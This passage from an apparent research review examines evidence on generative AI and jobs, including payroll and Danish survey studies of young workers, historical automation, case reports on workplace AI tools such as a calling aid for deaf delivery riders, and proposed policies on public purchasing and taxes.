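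The link between AI exposure and slower job growth for young people weakens most after an adjustment for education. Young people's employment grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces the difference to 9 points, and in a sample of firms followed only since 2021 it is no longer statistically significant. The smaller figure is more accurate if something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, has damaged the market for graduates. But if AI replaces the knowledge that universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect, and the larger figure is better. It is hard to tell from the data which explanation is right, because graduates hold no more than 35 percent of jobs in any of the least exposed occupations.

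The decline also began before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, and the gap in their favour among young workers widened by about 13 points up to mid-2020. It has since moved about 30 points the other way. Roughly 13 of those points reversed the pandemic boom, which had ended by November 2022, leaving about 17 to be explained. With the fullest set of adjustments, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab thinks other causes probably drove the earlier part. The delay is not very surprising, since few firms could have replaced a trainee with the models of early 2023.

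National surveys show a much smaller gap. The table compares ADP's payrolls with the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau. For full-time employees aged 22 to 25, it shows growth from 2022 to 2024 in the most exposed fifth of occupations minus growth in the least exposed fifth, in percentage points.

| Sector | ADP payrolls | Census survey |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13.2 | −1.9 |
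| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | −10.9 | −4.9 |
| Manufacturing, construction and other goods | −3.7 | +5.7 |
| Leisure and other services | −8.0 | −1.5 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |

The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services, where AI has the most obvious uses. They differ most for schools, hospitals and government, where the survey shows growth in exposed jobs for young people. Perhaps some graduates who would once have joined a bank or a software firm now do office work for a hospital. The Census Bureau also changed how it weights the survey in 2024, and without the weights the overall gap is −4.2 rather than −1.9. Even so, the 19 percent figure applies to firms like those in ADP's sample, and the national shortfall is probably smaller.

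Comparisons between occupations inside the same firm also provide weaker evidence than they did before. In these comparisons, the estimated shortfall in the most exposed fifth of occupations is about 7 percent. Under the stricter rules for choosing firms that the researchers used in 2025, that estimate could be due to chance, but the estimate of around 12 percent for the next most exposed fifth still holds.

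### Danish firms that adopted chatbots

If AI causes the decline, firms that use AI should account for most of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't check this, because ADP conceals the firms' identities. They could only show that young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell furthest, by about 19 percent, in the states where people use Claude most.

Danish data allow a more direct test. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The survey covered 11 exposed occupations, including teaching, accountancy and software development. The researchers linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release.

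After allowing for earlier differences in pay, researchers found that chatbots had made no detectable difference to pay or hours, and they could rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. The same was true of people who used a chatbot daily and of those who said it saved them more than an hour a day. People who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9 percent more than similar people who neither used them nor were encouraged to, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed.

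Danish records also show falling employment among early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI. The fall was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others, even where the employer had also bought a company chatbot and trained its staff. This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the decline, at least in Denmark up to the end of 2024.

This evidence is not conclusive, because the study compares adopters with non-adopters and would miss anything that affected both equally. A firm that expects AI to do its junior work soon may stop hiring before it buys any. Adopters might also take customers from rivals without AI, which would then cut jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard call this problem the "missing intercept" and think such spillovers are small, partly because the 11 occupations together accounted for a steady 20 percent of all hours and earnings in Denmark. That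 is reassuring about total employment, but it is weaker evidence about early-career workers, who are a small part of it.

The Danish study mostly tests AI as a tool, because the chatbots firms used in 2024 answered questions and drafted text for a person who decided what to do with it. Its results suggest that such tools didn't raise their users' pay or put many people out of work. The study can't show what happens when firms give whole pieces of work to agents, which became practical for far more work in 2025 and 2026.

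The surveys found changes that do not show up in payroll records. About 8 percent of chatbot users had taken on new tasks because of AI where employers did nothing to promote it, compared with roughly 17 percent where employers did. Acemoglu and colleagues regard new tasks as the best thing technology can offer workers, but 35 percent of these tasks consisted of checking AI's output or making sure its use followed the rules. Many teachers, for example, now try to detect homework written by AI. People with new AI-related tasks did not get larger pay rises than others, perhaps because these tasks do not yet require scarce skills.

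Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation, especially into IT support and office work. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. This fits the hope that AI opens better jobs to people without the usual background. But people often change occupation to earn more, and the comparison is with all workers rather than with people who switched without using a chatbot.

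### Why other studies disagree

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because studies look at different groups of people. Yale University's Budget Lab found little relationship between AI exposure and total employment, and *AI and Jobs: The Final Word (Until the Next One)*, by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, found no effect on the labour market as a whole. An earlier Yale study, described in CFO Brew's *AI’s changes to the labor market may be slow in coming* (2025), compared how the mix of occupations has changed since ChatGPT's release with how it changed after computers and the internet arrived. It concluded that generative AI had not disrupted the labour market. These results are consistent with Brynjolfsson and colleagues' first finding but hardly test the second, because the household survey that Yale used includes only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 in a typical month.

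Findings on young workers conflict more sharply. Lambert and Schindler also found that the junior share of new recruits is shrinking in exposed occupations, but they attribute this to remote work making newcomers harder to train. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran nearly the same analysis on ADP's payrolls and found that AI exposure predicted the decline, while remote work added little. The data seem to explain the difference. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements and identified junior workers by role, whereas the payroll study used age. Payrolls are better evidence of who has a job, but these come from firms that are larger than average. Occupations that suit remote work also tend to suit AI, so no analysis can separate their effects cleanly.

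The other American studies also disagree. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI, relative to other firms, while senior employment hardly changed. That contradicts the Danish result, but the two studies use different definitions of adoption. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger infer it from job advertisements for people with AI skills. A firm that recruits someone to build AI into its operations has probably adopted it more extensively than one that lets its staff use a chatbot, and may also be more likely to be reorganising for other reasons. Tucker, using US government records, found that hiring of early-career workers fell in exposed industries just after ChatGPT appeared, although some of the trend may have started earlier. Johnston and Makridis found that employment rose in exposed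 sectors up to 2024, which can happen even if young people's employment in those sectors falls.

These studies make it likely that prospects have worsened for young people entering office jobs exposed to AI in the United States. AI is a plausible cause of part of this decline, and a more plausible one for the period since 2024 than for 2023. Nobody has yet shown how large that part is.

### Two centuries of automation

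Three and a half years is a short time to judge a technology. The longer record shows that automation has not made human work scarce, but the people it displaced often did not share in the recovery. British handloom weavers, for example, saw their earnings collapse. Factories wiped out most of their workshops fairly quickly after 1815, and Acemoglu and colleagues point out that the mills didn't need the weavers' expertise. The mills mainly hired indentured children and unmarried women for low-paid and often dangerous work. British wages eventually rose as railways, new manufacturing industries and growing offices created better-paid tasks, but too late for most of the weavers.

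The evidence from the labour share, the portion of income that goes to workers, is also mixed. In the United States it rose during the first eight decades of the twentieth century, although factories and offices automated a great deal. Between 1981 and 2016 it fell from 58 percent of national income to 52, and in manufacturing it fell from 74 percent of value added to 46. Yet workers still receive a larger share in rich countries, which automate most, than in poor ones. In 2020 the share was about 60 percent in North America and 43 percent in North Africa.

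Acemoglu and colleagues argue that this happened because, since about 1980, automation has taken over workers' tasks faster than new tasks have appeared. The timing fits, but labor's share could have fallen for other reasons, such as weaker trade unions and imports from lower-wage countries. The decline is also not yet much evidence of AI's effects. Capital's share of income has been rising for a long time, although the Stanford Digital Economy Lab classes the rise as strong evidence of an AI "takeoff", its term for explosive growth driven by AI. Seven of the lab's 12 indicators show no sign of a takeoff.

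New work is the most encouraging part of the record. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate by Autor and others that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. Over those 78 years, the share of workers in new specialties rose by an average of about 0.8 percentage points a year. If AI removed old work at several times that rate, new work would have to appear much faster than it did over that period to make up for the loss.

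New work also doesn't necessarily go to the people who need it. From 1940 to 1980, it appeared in much the same kinds of jobs as existing work, so a machinist whose task disappeared might learn to run a numerically controlled machine. After 1980, automation mostly removed factory and clerical work, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial and often required a degree. This time young graduates seem to be under pressure, and if the codified-knowledge explanation is right, more formal education may not help them as it helped earlier generations.

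Ride-hailing shows why employment figures need to be read alongside pay. The number of American drivers rose sharply between 2000 and 2018, but their pay fell relative to the average worker's. Similarly, rising employment where people use AI as a tool would not prove that their skill had become more valuable, unless pay rose too. The new driving jobs also may not last, since driverless taxis now compete with the drivers the apps brought in.

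History is a limited guide to AI mainly because earlier machines could not learn the new tasks they helped to create. A power loom could not keep a railway's accounts, so people got that work. An AI system that can learn a new occupation as fast as a person can might take both the old tasks and the new ones, and the record since 1800 contains no such case. Stable payrolls are also not very reassuring, given what happened in weaving. Mechanical spinning came before the power loom and gave weavers more work than ever, so employment records from those years would have shown a thriving trade.

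## Case reports and surveys on how workplace AI is designed

Payroll records cover whole occupations, so they can't show why one AI product adds to its users' skill and another makes that skill unnecessary. Reports on individual products come closer to explaining this. Acemoglu and colleagues describe four products already in use that they consider good or potentially good for workers, and they are still developing a fifth, for teachers. Only one of the four comes with data on pay.

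### Help for electricians and patent examiners

The French company Schneider Electric has built a real version of the fault-finding software in the electrician example. A technician enters photographs and details of faulty equipment, and a language model compares them with a large database of known problems, most of them documented by experienced electricians. It then suggests what to try, step by step.

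The only reported result is that the average maintenance report takes half as long as before. Engineers with graduate degrees used to write these reports from factories' sensor data and help tickets, then translate them into the customer's language. The AI assistant now drafts and translates the reports, and the engineers correct them. Acemoglu and colleagues write that the assistant also lets people take on harder assignments, but they give no figures for that and have no data on wages. They expect demand for electricians and engineers to rise, but accept that less experienced technicians may start to compete with senior ones.

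According to the Miami Herald's *AI doesn't have to mean layoffs*, a reprint of a *New York Times* report, Schneider chose to use AI in manufacturing to make workers more productive rather than replace them. Even if Schneider is sincere, a firm that needs half as many hours for each report will need fewer engineers unless it finds them other work.

The second product helps examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office, who must search older documents to decide whether an invention is new. They used to search by keyword, author or date, and could spend a full day going through thousands of documents for one application. The office began adding AI to its search software in 2021. With a feature called More Like This, an examiner picks a relevant document and the software finds others about similar ideas, even if they use different words. The examiner can give more weight to the novel part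 of the invention and less to common industry terms. A search takes seconds instead of the hours it took with the old software.

By June 2024, almost 80 percent of patent examiners had used at least one of the AI search features. This shows that the tools are popular but doesn't show that patents are better. Acemoglu and colleagues say examiners now find more relevant references, but they report no measure of the quality of decisions and no data on pay or staffing. They tentatively conclude that the tools make examiners' expertise more valuable. That depends on examiners using the time saved to compare inventions in more depth. If they only work faster, the office may need less of their labour.

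### A telephone voice for deaf delivery riders

The best evidence comes from one of China's two main food delivery platforms. Riders often have to phone customers to get through the gate of an apartment complex or into a lift, which is hard for riders who are deaf or hard of hearing. In mid-2022 the platform gave these riders a calling tool. The rider picks a ready-made message or types one, such as a request for a door code, and the tool phones the customer and reads the message in a natural-sounding AI voice. The customer also hears that the rider has a hearing impairment.

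*Empowering Inclusive Work* (Chen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) compared the change in deaf riders' results after the tool arrived with the change in other riders' results over the same period. Chen and Hoffman gave the main figures in an interview published by the Hoover Institution (2026).

| Measure | Deaf riders compared with others, before the tool | After the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | 10% lower | One-third of the gap closed |
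| Speed of the final delivery to the customer | Slower | About three-quarters of the gap closed |
| Very late deliveries | More common | Gap closed |
| Bad ratings | More than 30% higher | About two-thirds of the gap closed |
| Hours worked | Longer | Longer still |
| Rate of quitting | 41% lower | Lower still |
| Profit for the platform | Higher | Higher still |

For every 100 yuan that other riders earned in an hour, deaf riders earned 90 before the tool and about 93 after it, a rise of nearly 4 percent. Their total income rose by more because they also worked longer. The gains were concentrated among riders with profound hearing loss, who needed the tool most, so an unrelated change on the platform is unlikely to explain them. The rival platform soon introduced a similar tool, and the results hold when the researchers leave out the months when only one platform had such a tool.

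The size of the effect is less certain. All accounts of the study agree that deaf riders did better, but they differ on how much. According to a summary from the American Enterprise Institute, the pay gap shrank from 8 percent to 3 percent. The Shanghai news site Shine reports that deaf riders' extra time at the delivery stage fell from 27 seconds to 16.7, a drop of well under half. Acemoglu and colleagues, citing a 2025 version of the study, date the tool to 2024 and write that it completely closed the gap in customer reviews.

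The riders gained partly because of how the platform pays them. Every rider gets the same rate per delivery, so one who finishes sooner earns more per hour without asking for a rise. A salaried engineer who writes a report in half the time earns the same as before. Fines for bad ratings had also caused about a tenth of the pay gap, and deaf riders now avoid some of them. The platform could still take back the riders' gains by lowering the rate.

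By the definitions of Acemoglu and colleagues, the calling tool looks more like expertise-levelling technology than technology that creates new tasks. But other riders had little to lose from it, because phoning a customer is not a scarce skill and none of them was earning extra for being able to do it.

In China Services Info's *'Silent riders' thrive, show resilience in digital era*, a deaf taxi driver who uses text-to-speech says that typing is slower than talking and that some passengers hang up when they hear the AI voice. The delivery tool offers ready-made messages, which avoid some of the typing.

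### The same technology for help and for control

Empowerment Companion is an AI assistant for cleaners. A start-up developed it with a social enterprise in the Pacific Northwest that employs people with disabilities. A language model reads the day's work orders and gives each cleaner prompts, which it repeats as often as necessary. A cleaner facing a stubborn grease stain can get advice on which product to use and a video of the technique. The software also uses a camera to check whether the job meets the terms of the contract, and sends the cleaner back to anything unfinished.

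Acemoglu and colleagues contrast the Companion with Amazon Flex, the phone app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses ("deactivates") some of its delivery drivers. They guess that the two products are technically much alike, and write that the difference is "intention rather than technology". The Companion is supposed to make cleaners more independent, whereas Amazon apparently uses Flex to enforce central control. They give no figures on output, pay or staff turnover for either product, so their comparison only illustrates the idea.

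Intention is also a weak safeguard, because neither a buyer nor a worker can inspect it and a new owner can change it. The Companion already audits cleaning by camera. This helps cleaners finish the job if only they see the results, but a supervisor who receives the results could count the failures and use them to discipline the cleaner. Acemoglu and colleagues admit they can't rule this out, since employers may decide the Companion would be more profitable if used like Flex.

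Employers can already choose from hundreds of AI surveillance systems. The call centre company Teleperformance has used cameras in the homes of its staff in Colombia. Software analyses the pictures and logs people as "idle" if they do not touch the keyboard or mouse for a set time. If it detects someone eating at their desk or looking at a phone, it sends managers a screenshot. Research has linked surveillance to worse self-reported mental health among workers. An undercover reporter found warehouse staff skipping toilet breaks to keep their jobs.

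Monitoring software can affect workers' pay as well as their comfort. A firm that can't see how hard people work has a reason to pay them well or share its profits, so that they want to do a good job and keep it. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that firms have less reason to do this once managers can enforce effort directly. Workers can then end up poorer, even though the software takes over none of their tasks and may raise output. The researchers present this as reasoning, not as a measured effect of AI.

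### O'Reilly's three questions

The table puts the three questions from the end of O'Reilly's essay to each product.

| Product | Does it make new things possible? | Does it widen who can do them? | Who receives the gains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider's assistant | Perhaps harder repairs, but nobody has counted them | Probably, by helping less experienced technicians | Unknown; no wage data |
| More Like This | Perhaps deeper comparisons with older inventions | No sign of it; the users are trained examiners | Unknown; no wage data |
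| Calling tool for deaf riders | Yes, phone calls to customers | Yes, especially for people with profound hearing loss | Riders and the platform both gained |
| Empowerment Companion | Perhaps more kinds of cleaning work | Probably, for workers who need prompts | Unknown; no wage data |
| Amazon Flex | Little sign of it | Unclear | Unknown; no wage data in the comparison |

Someone who knows the product can make a fair guess at the first two answers. The third depends on pay, competition and bargaining, and only the rider study has data on it. Even that study does not show how the platform and the riders divided the total gain.

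The questions also don't cover who gives the orders. A delivery app could open a job to thousands of people and pay them decently while tracking every minute of their day and dismissing them automatically. It would pass O'Reilly's test, even though he objects to treating people as components.

### What workers say they want

In 2025, Shao and colleagues at Stanford University surveyed workers about 844 tasks in 104 occupations, rather than about AI in general. They used a five-level scale, from full automation to essential human control. Workers were comfortable with AI handling information but preferred to keep interpersonal and organisational work, according to *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Asking about tasks makes sense because the same accountant may be glad to hand over data entry but not a client meeting.

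Ranjit and colleagues used the scale in their own survey of 202 American workers. They asked how much of the worker's collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", and this wording shows how hard it is to ask what workers want. A designer who loves drawing layouts could honestly answer "very little" and still hate to lose the work.

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether AI threatens the parts of a job that people enjoy. Workers rated 171 computer-based tasks, and GPT-4o, imitating workers, rated 10,131. The researchers used patents to estimate which tasks AI was likely to affect. Those tasks scored higher for happiness and for freedom in how to do the work, while less exposed tasks involved more personal contact and emotional awareness. The researchers also report that exposed tasks are more creative, but this result came from GPT-4o's ratings and did not appear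 when they used only human answers. They counted differences as small as a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, so the pattern may be real but small.

The survey found a much bigger gap between workers and developers. The researchers asked 197 people in technical jobs how they would design AI for the same tasks. Workers wanted it to be straightforward, while developers wanted it to be polite, with an average difference of 1.6 points in the 16 sectors where they clearly disagreed. In several sectors, workers also preferred tolerant and flexible software, while developers favoured strict and determined software. A teacher, for example, may want to accept late coursework without a fixed penalty. But these developers had not built the products the workers use, so the survey compares two groups' preferences and can't show that existing products are badly designed.

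Even people who constantly use AI disagree about whether they want it to behave like a colleague. Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,534 Microsoft employees for *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* About half rated how much 75 qualities mattered in a human co-worker, and the rest rated the same qualities for AI. Those who rated AI were divided over whether it should show warmth, take initiative or own the outcome of its work. Microsoft sells AI, so its staff are probably more accepting of it than most workers.

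In a 2024 survey that Acemoglu and colleagues cite, 52 percent of American workers worried about how AI would affect their jobs. Among those who used AI at work, 42 percent thought it would reduce their own future opportunities, compared with 30 percent of those who did not. In Anthropic's survey of Claude users, by contrast, the people who automated most were the most optimistic. The samples may explain the difference, because Anthropic surveyed its own customers, while many people who use AI at work did not choose it. The 2024 figures also predate the wide use of agents, and they measure worry about AI, not what kind of AI people would accept.

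### Workers' wishes and employers' purchases

None of these surveys gave workers a budget, and in most workplaces the employer chooses the software. The Star's *AI doesn't have to mean layoffs* (2026) reports that many chief executives judge their success with AI by how many jobs they can eliminate. Brynjolfsson told the *New York Times*, the article's source, that this reflects "a very narrow understanding" of what AI can do. Sellers respond to what buyers want. In a panel discussion reported by MIT Sloan, Acemoglu says that most large AI companies profit from automation, scale and data collection, and that their general-purpose models do not meet the particular needs of electricians, teachers or plumbers.

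*When Does AI Augment Work?* (Wu, Ziems and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18.9 percent of firms in Singapore told the government they had redesigned roles because of AI, while only 6.2 percent said they had reduced headcount. Firms have an obvious reason to describe their plans favorably, and a redesigned role can be worse than the old one. Still, the figures suggest that executives who count eliminated jobs may not be typical.

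Workers' preferences are also an imperfect guide. In one programming trial, students preferred the agent that left them understanding less. People may choose software that saves them effort now but makes them less employable later.

### When AI decides and people explain

Workers' needs change when software moves from giving advice to making decisions. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 people in the United States who regularly used such software, and watched them use it.

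Six doctors received suggestions from the software and made the final decision themselves. They mainly wanted to know when not to trust it. One radiologist wanted a warning if a scan was poor or unlike the images the AI had learned from. Experienced doctors preferred short signals they could check quickly, while trainees needed fuller explanations they could learn from. The software gave both groups the same output.

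Five people worked in banking, where software approved or refused loans but customers still asked the banker why. "Even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it", one said. The system might return only "no" or "refer with caution". Two bankers described bankruptcies that followed a medical problem or a natural disaster, circumstances the software could not take into account. The bankers needed reasons they could pass on, advice about what the customer could change, and a way to report exceptions.

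The last five included restaurant staff whose shifts and stations were assigned by an AI system, and managers whose colleagues expected them to follow an AI system's recommendations. For a recruiting director, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." A restaurant worker suspected that speed had something to do with why the same colleague was always at the bar, but could not find out. Explaining one day's assignment would not have helped, because the complaint was about a pattern over many weeks. The worker also missed talking to managers, who used to answer questions and teach people the job.

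Lee and colleagues call the bankers' problem "accountability-authority asymmetry", which means that people have to answer for decisions they no longer control. Sixteen interviews can't show how common it is. Each type of system also came from a different field, so some of the differences may be due to the field (medicine, banking or management) rather than how much the software decides. The problem is still easy to recognise. Because the software makes the decision and the person deals with the complaints, that person is neither using a tool nor competing with an AI worker.

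### Choosing what to hand over

Wu and colleagues, whose September 2026 paper came out of a workshop of researchers, companies and officials, propose judging the whole workflow instead of the AI system alone. By their definition, AI augments work only if it meets six conditions. A firm can check three of them when it introduces the system:

- The gain must remain after counting all the time people spend on checking, unusual cases and repairs.
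- People must have the skill, time, information and authority to challenge the AI and to carry on without it.
- Named people must be responsible for decisions and for recovery when something fails.

The other three take years to assess. Workers must keep learning, junior staff must still be able to enter the occupation and advance in it, and the job must keep its purpose.

The condition about net gain would change how a firm reads Schneider's result. Suppose the software cuts the time needed to write a report from an hour to 30 minutes, but the engineer then spends 20 minutes on unrecorded corrections. The true saving is 10 minutes. Somebody else may also have to do the extra work. Choudhuri and colleagues cite a survey in which 38 percent of American desk workers had received "workslop", poor AI-generated work from colleagues, and estimated that they spent 3.4 hours a month dealing with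 it.

Wu and colleagues decide what an agent may do by asking whether a qualified person can spot a bad result, whether anyone can reverse a mistake before it does serious harm, and how much is at stake. More Like This does well on most of these questions, since an examiner can reject an irrelevant document at once. But the examiner can't see a relevant document the search missed, so even a good tool may be easy to check for one kind of error and almost impossible to check for another. Automatic dismissal does badly because a driver may lose a week's income before a person reviews the case.

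No trial has tested the framework itself. Like the definition of pro-worker AI, it depends on results that a buyer can't know when buying. It is more useful as a checklist than as a way to classify products.

### Six design choices and the evidence for them

The cases and interviews suggest six choices that a builder or employer has to make. Most products mix the two columns.

| Choice | Extends the user | Directs or replaces the user |
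|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Gives hints, with fuller reasons for trainees | Supplies finished answers |
| First draft | The user writes or decides first and AI responds | AI writes and the user approves |
| Reasons | Shows what might make the result wrong | Gives only the result |
| Override | The user can change the result and record why | The user must defend any departure from it |
| Answering for errors | The person responsible can change the decision | The person responsible can only explain it |
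| Records | The worker can see them, learn from them and dispute them | Managers use them to enforce compliance |

The strongest evidence is for AI that teaches, and it comes from the school trial in which giving students hints prevented the fall in exam scores. But an employer with a deadline may not want software that withholds answers.

Some experimental evidence also supports letting the user go first. Choudhuri and colleagues cite research in which people who had to think for themselves before seeing AI's advice were less likely to rely on it when they shouldn't, though they liked the software less. Wu and colleagues recommend that survey researchers write the questions and do the first analysis themselves, partly because an AI draft would influence their judgement and partly because junior staff learn from this work. Ranjit and colleagues suggest making users write down two or three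 ideas before AI drafts anything, but have not tested this. Letting the user go first takes more time, however. Schneider's software saves time by writing the first draft, so the feature that makes it useful may also create the risk.

Showing reasons is less helpful than it sounds, because other research cited by Choudhuri and colleagues found that transparency can make people more likely to accept AI's advice whether or not it is correct. The warning the radiologist requested, about when the software tends to fail, might work better than reasons for its answer, but the interviews can't establish that.

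Being able to override an AI tool doesn't guarantee better decisions. The radiologists described by Autor and Manyika could overrule theirs, but having the tool did not make them more accurate. Override is most valuable when the person has information the software lacks, like the bankers who knew why a customer had gone bankrupt.

There is little evidence on who answers for errors. The organisation-chart experiment did not test whether a named owner checks more carefully, and the bankers' experience gives reason to doubt that naming an owner is enough. Wu and colleagues add that the responsible person needs enough information to reconstruct how the decision was made.

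No study has given two groups of workers the same record-keeping software and let only one group's managers see the data, although a cleaning company could run that trial cheaply. As a remedy, Wu and colleagues want firms to keep a record of each workflow, including the time people spend on checking, the errors they miss and the effects on their skills. Such a record could show that an AI system takes more effort than it saves, but a manager who wants to rank staff could also use it to monitor them in great detail.

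## Policies proposed to steer AI toward helping workers

Many employers could buy software that teaches their staff but prefer software that replaces them. If tools that extend people's skill made more money, firms would eventually buy them and developers would build them without government action. The case for steering AI therefore depends on showing that the most profitable choice is often wrong for society. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that it is, partly because of how firms pay people and partly because of how AI companies make money.

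### How a firm can gain from automation that lowers output

Many people earn more than they could get in another job. Economists call the difference a rent. It may exist because a union bargained for it, because a licence keeps competitors out, or because the employer pays extra to motivate its staff. Higher pay for rare skills or dangerous work is not a rent. A rent raises what the firm pays for a worker without raising the value of the worker's time to the rest of the economy.

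Suppose a technician earns $40.50 an hour and could earn $30 elsewhere, doing work worth $30. A machine can do the technician's job for $36 an hour. The firm can instead spend $10 an hour on a tool that lets the technician produce $13 more per hour. The table shows who gains or loses from each choice, and how much per hour.

| Choice | Firm | Technician | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine replaces the technician | +$4.50 | −$10.50 | −$6 |
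| Technician gets the tool | +$3 | 0 | +$3 |

The firm chooses the machine, even though the economy spends $36 to free up labour worth $30. If the machine cost less than $30, replacing the technician would raise total output, but the technician would still be worse off.

*Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) estimates that the American jobs from which automation displaced people between 1980 and 2016 paid an average of 35 percent more than those workers' next jobs, a premium economists call a rent. It calculates that automation cut costs enough to raise productivity by 3 percent over the period, but that the loss of high-rent jobs cancelled 60 to 90 percent of the gain.

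Some of the evidence comes from wages within groups of similar workers. In the groups most exposed to automation, pay fell most between the 70th and 95th percentiles, where workers with the group's better jobs would be. These groups also moved out of industries and occupations that pay a given worker unusually well, and out of jobs that people rarely quit.

But nobody can observe a rent directly. If some of the extra pay rewarded skills missing from the data, automation wasted less than estimated. The period studied also ended before firms could buy generative AI. The clearest signs of harm from AI so far are among people in their early twenties, who have had little time to get into jobs that pay such rents, so this mechanism may explain less of what is happening now.

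### Why developers may not build the alternative

AI companies build what their customers will pay for, and managers who want to cut payroll ask for automation. Acemoglu and colleagues add that the leading companies already have the skills and sales operations to supply large businesses with automation software. Start-ups often build on those companies' models or hope to be bought by one of them, so they copy their strategy. Automation products are also ready to sell, whereas a tool that creates new kinds of work may need years of investment. Workers may also resist a tool that requires learning new skills.

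Ideology is another cause, according to the paper. Since its beginnings, AI research has aimed at machines that can outperform people at every cognitive task, and many researchers regard AGI as the field's highest goal. This belief can influence which projects get money and talent, though it can't make a technology feasible.

The paper acknowledges a simpler explanation. Tools for workers may be technically harder to build or less profitable than the alternatives, and firms may also expect AGI to make such tools obsolete. Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that AGI is close and doubt that this is the full explanation. But the possibility that firms expect obsolescence has become harder to dismiss since they wrote in February 2026. If the length of software task that AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will double ten times while a start-up spends three years developing an assistant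 for electricians. An investor could reasonably hesitate to fund that start-up even if the market worked perfectly.

The paper also doesn't measure how much AI investment goes into each type of product. It relies on what it calls anecdotal evidence and an "informal assessment". The claim that markets build too few of these tools is plausible but unproven.

### Nine policy directions

Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine policy directions. Gans objects that none has an obvious connection to a bias in the market. He points out that economists decided fossil fuels were a problem because polluters didn't pay for the damage, and he asks what the price of AI leaves out. The table lists the market bias that most closely matches each proposal.

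| Direction | What the government would do | Problem it comes closest to addressing |
|---|---|---|
| Health care and education | Use public spending to demand AI that supports staff | Too few buyers for such tools |
| Expertise in government | Set up a federal group to advise agencies on AI | None directly, but the other measures need it |
| Research grants | Fund work on how people and AI can collaborate | Researchers' focus on AGI |
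| Prizes | Reward the best of several competing products | The risk that officials back the wrong one |
| Taxes | Tax hiring and training like equipment and software | A tax incentive to replace people |
| Competition | Scrutinise mergers and predatory pricing | Start-ups' dependence on dominant companies |
| Worker voice | Give workers a say and limit intrusive or untested AI | Managers' incentive to eliminate rents |
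| Rights over expertise | Give people more control over AI trained on their work | Companies' free use of other people's know-how |
| Licensing | Let less-trained staff do more with AI's help | Professions that keep newcomers out |

Gans has a point about several of these proposals. Expertise in government would be useful whatever AI did to jobs. Looser licensing would let nurse practitioners take on some of doctors' work, which doctors would not consider pro-worker. It would also weaken one reason to automate jobs by reducing the rents that make people expensive to employ, but this would lower their pay.

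According to the paper, prizes pose a political problem. China supports many competing firms in the industries it wants to develop and lets most of them fail, but American politicians might find it difficult to defend a programme in which most of the companies that received public money went bankrupt.

### Public purchasing in health care and education

The government probably has the most influence as a customer. The United States spent $4.9 trillion on health care in 2023, and public insurance programmes paid $2.1 trillion of it. Public money also covers 92 percent of spending on schools and 39 percent on higher education. The federal government spent almost $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024. Public health insurance, which the states help to fund, pays out about 700 times as much.

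Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that governments set goals for AI that supports nurses and teachers and buy products that meet those goals, but they don't want officials to design the software. They also suggest adjusting what public insurance pays for care. For example, Medicare could pay for more treatment by nurse practitioners who use AI.

Two earlier programmes show that public money can spread a technology quickly. About 10 percent of American hospitals had electronic health records in 2009, when Congress passed a law that rewarded hospitals for adopting them and penalised those that didn't. Within a decade, nearly all had them. Another federal programme subsidises internet access in schools, and 95 percent of public school classrooms had Wi-Fi by 2021.

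Officials can easily check whether a hospital has electronic records, but they would find it much harder to check whether software had made nurses' expertise more valuable. The proposal about nurse practitioners shows why. It would raise demand for nurses by letting them compete with doctors, but by the paper's own classification that is expertise-levelling technology, whose effect on workers is mixed. The proposal may still be good, because patients would gain from cheaper and more available care.

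### Taxes on people and software

According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the US tax code taxes firms much more heavily for hiring people than for buying algorithms to automate the work. They want additional spending on workers and on algorithms to be taxed at the same rate.

Corporate tax, at a rate of 21 percent, accounts for little of the difference because firms can immediately deduct both wages and the full cost of qualifying equipment. Tax Policy Center's *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions* (2025) explains the equipment deduction, which a 2025 law allows. The difference comes mainly from payroll taxes, which take 7.65 percent of pay from the employer and another 7.65 percent from the employee, although most of the tax stops at an annual pay limit. The table compares $100 of wages below that limit with $100 of equipment or software that qualifies for the immediate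 deduction.

| | Wages | Equipment or software |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $100.00 | $100.00 |
| Employer's payroll tax | $7.65 | 0 |
| Corporate tax saved by the deduction | −$22.61 | −$21.00 |
| Final cost to a profitable firm | $85.04 | $79.00 |

The person therefore costs the firm 7.65 percent more than software priced the same as their wage. The full difference is larger, because the employee also pays payroll and income tax and may demand higher wages to compensate. But software is taxed too, because the company that sells it pays tax on its profits and staff.

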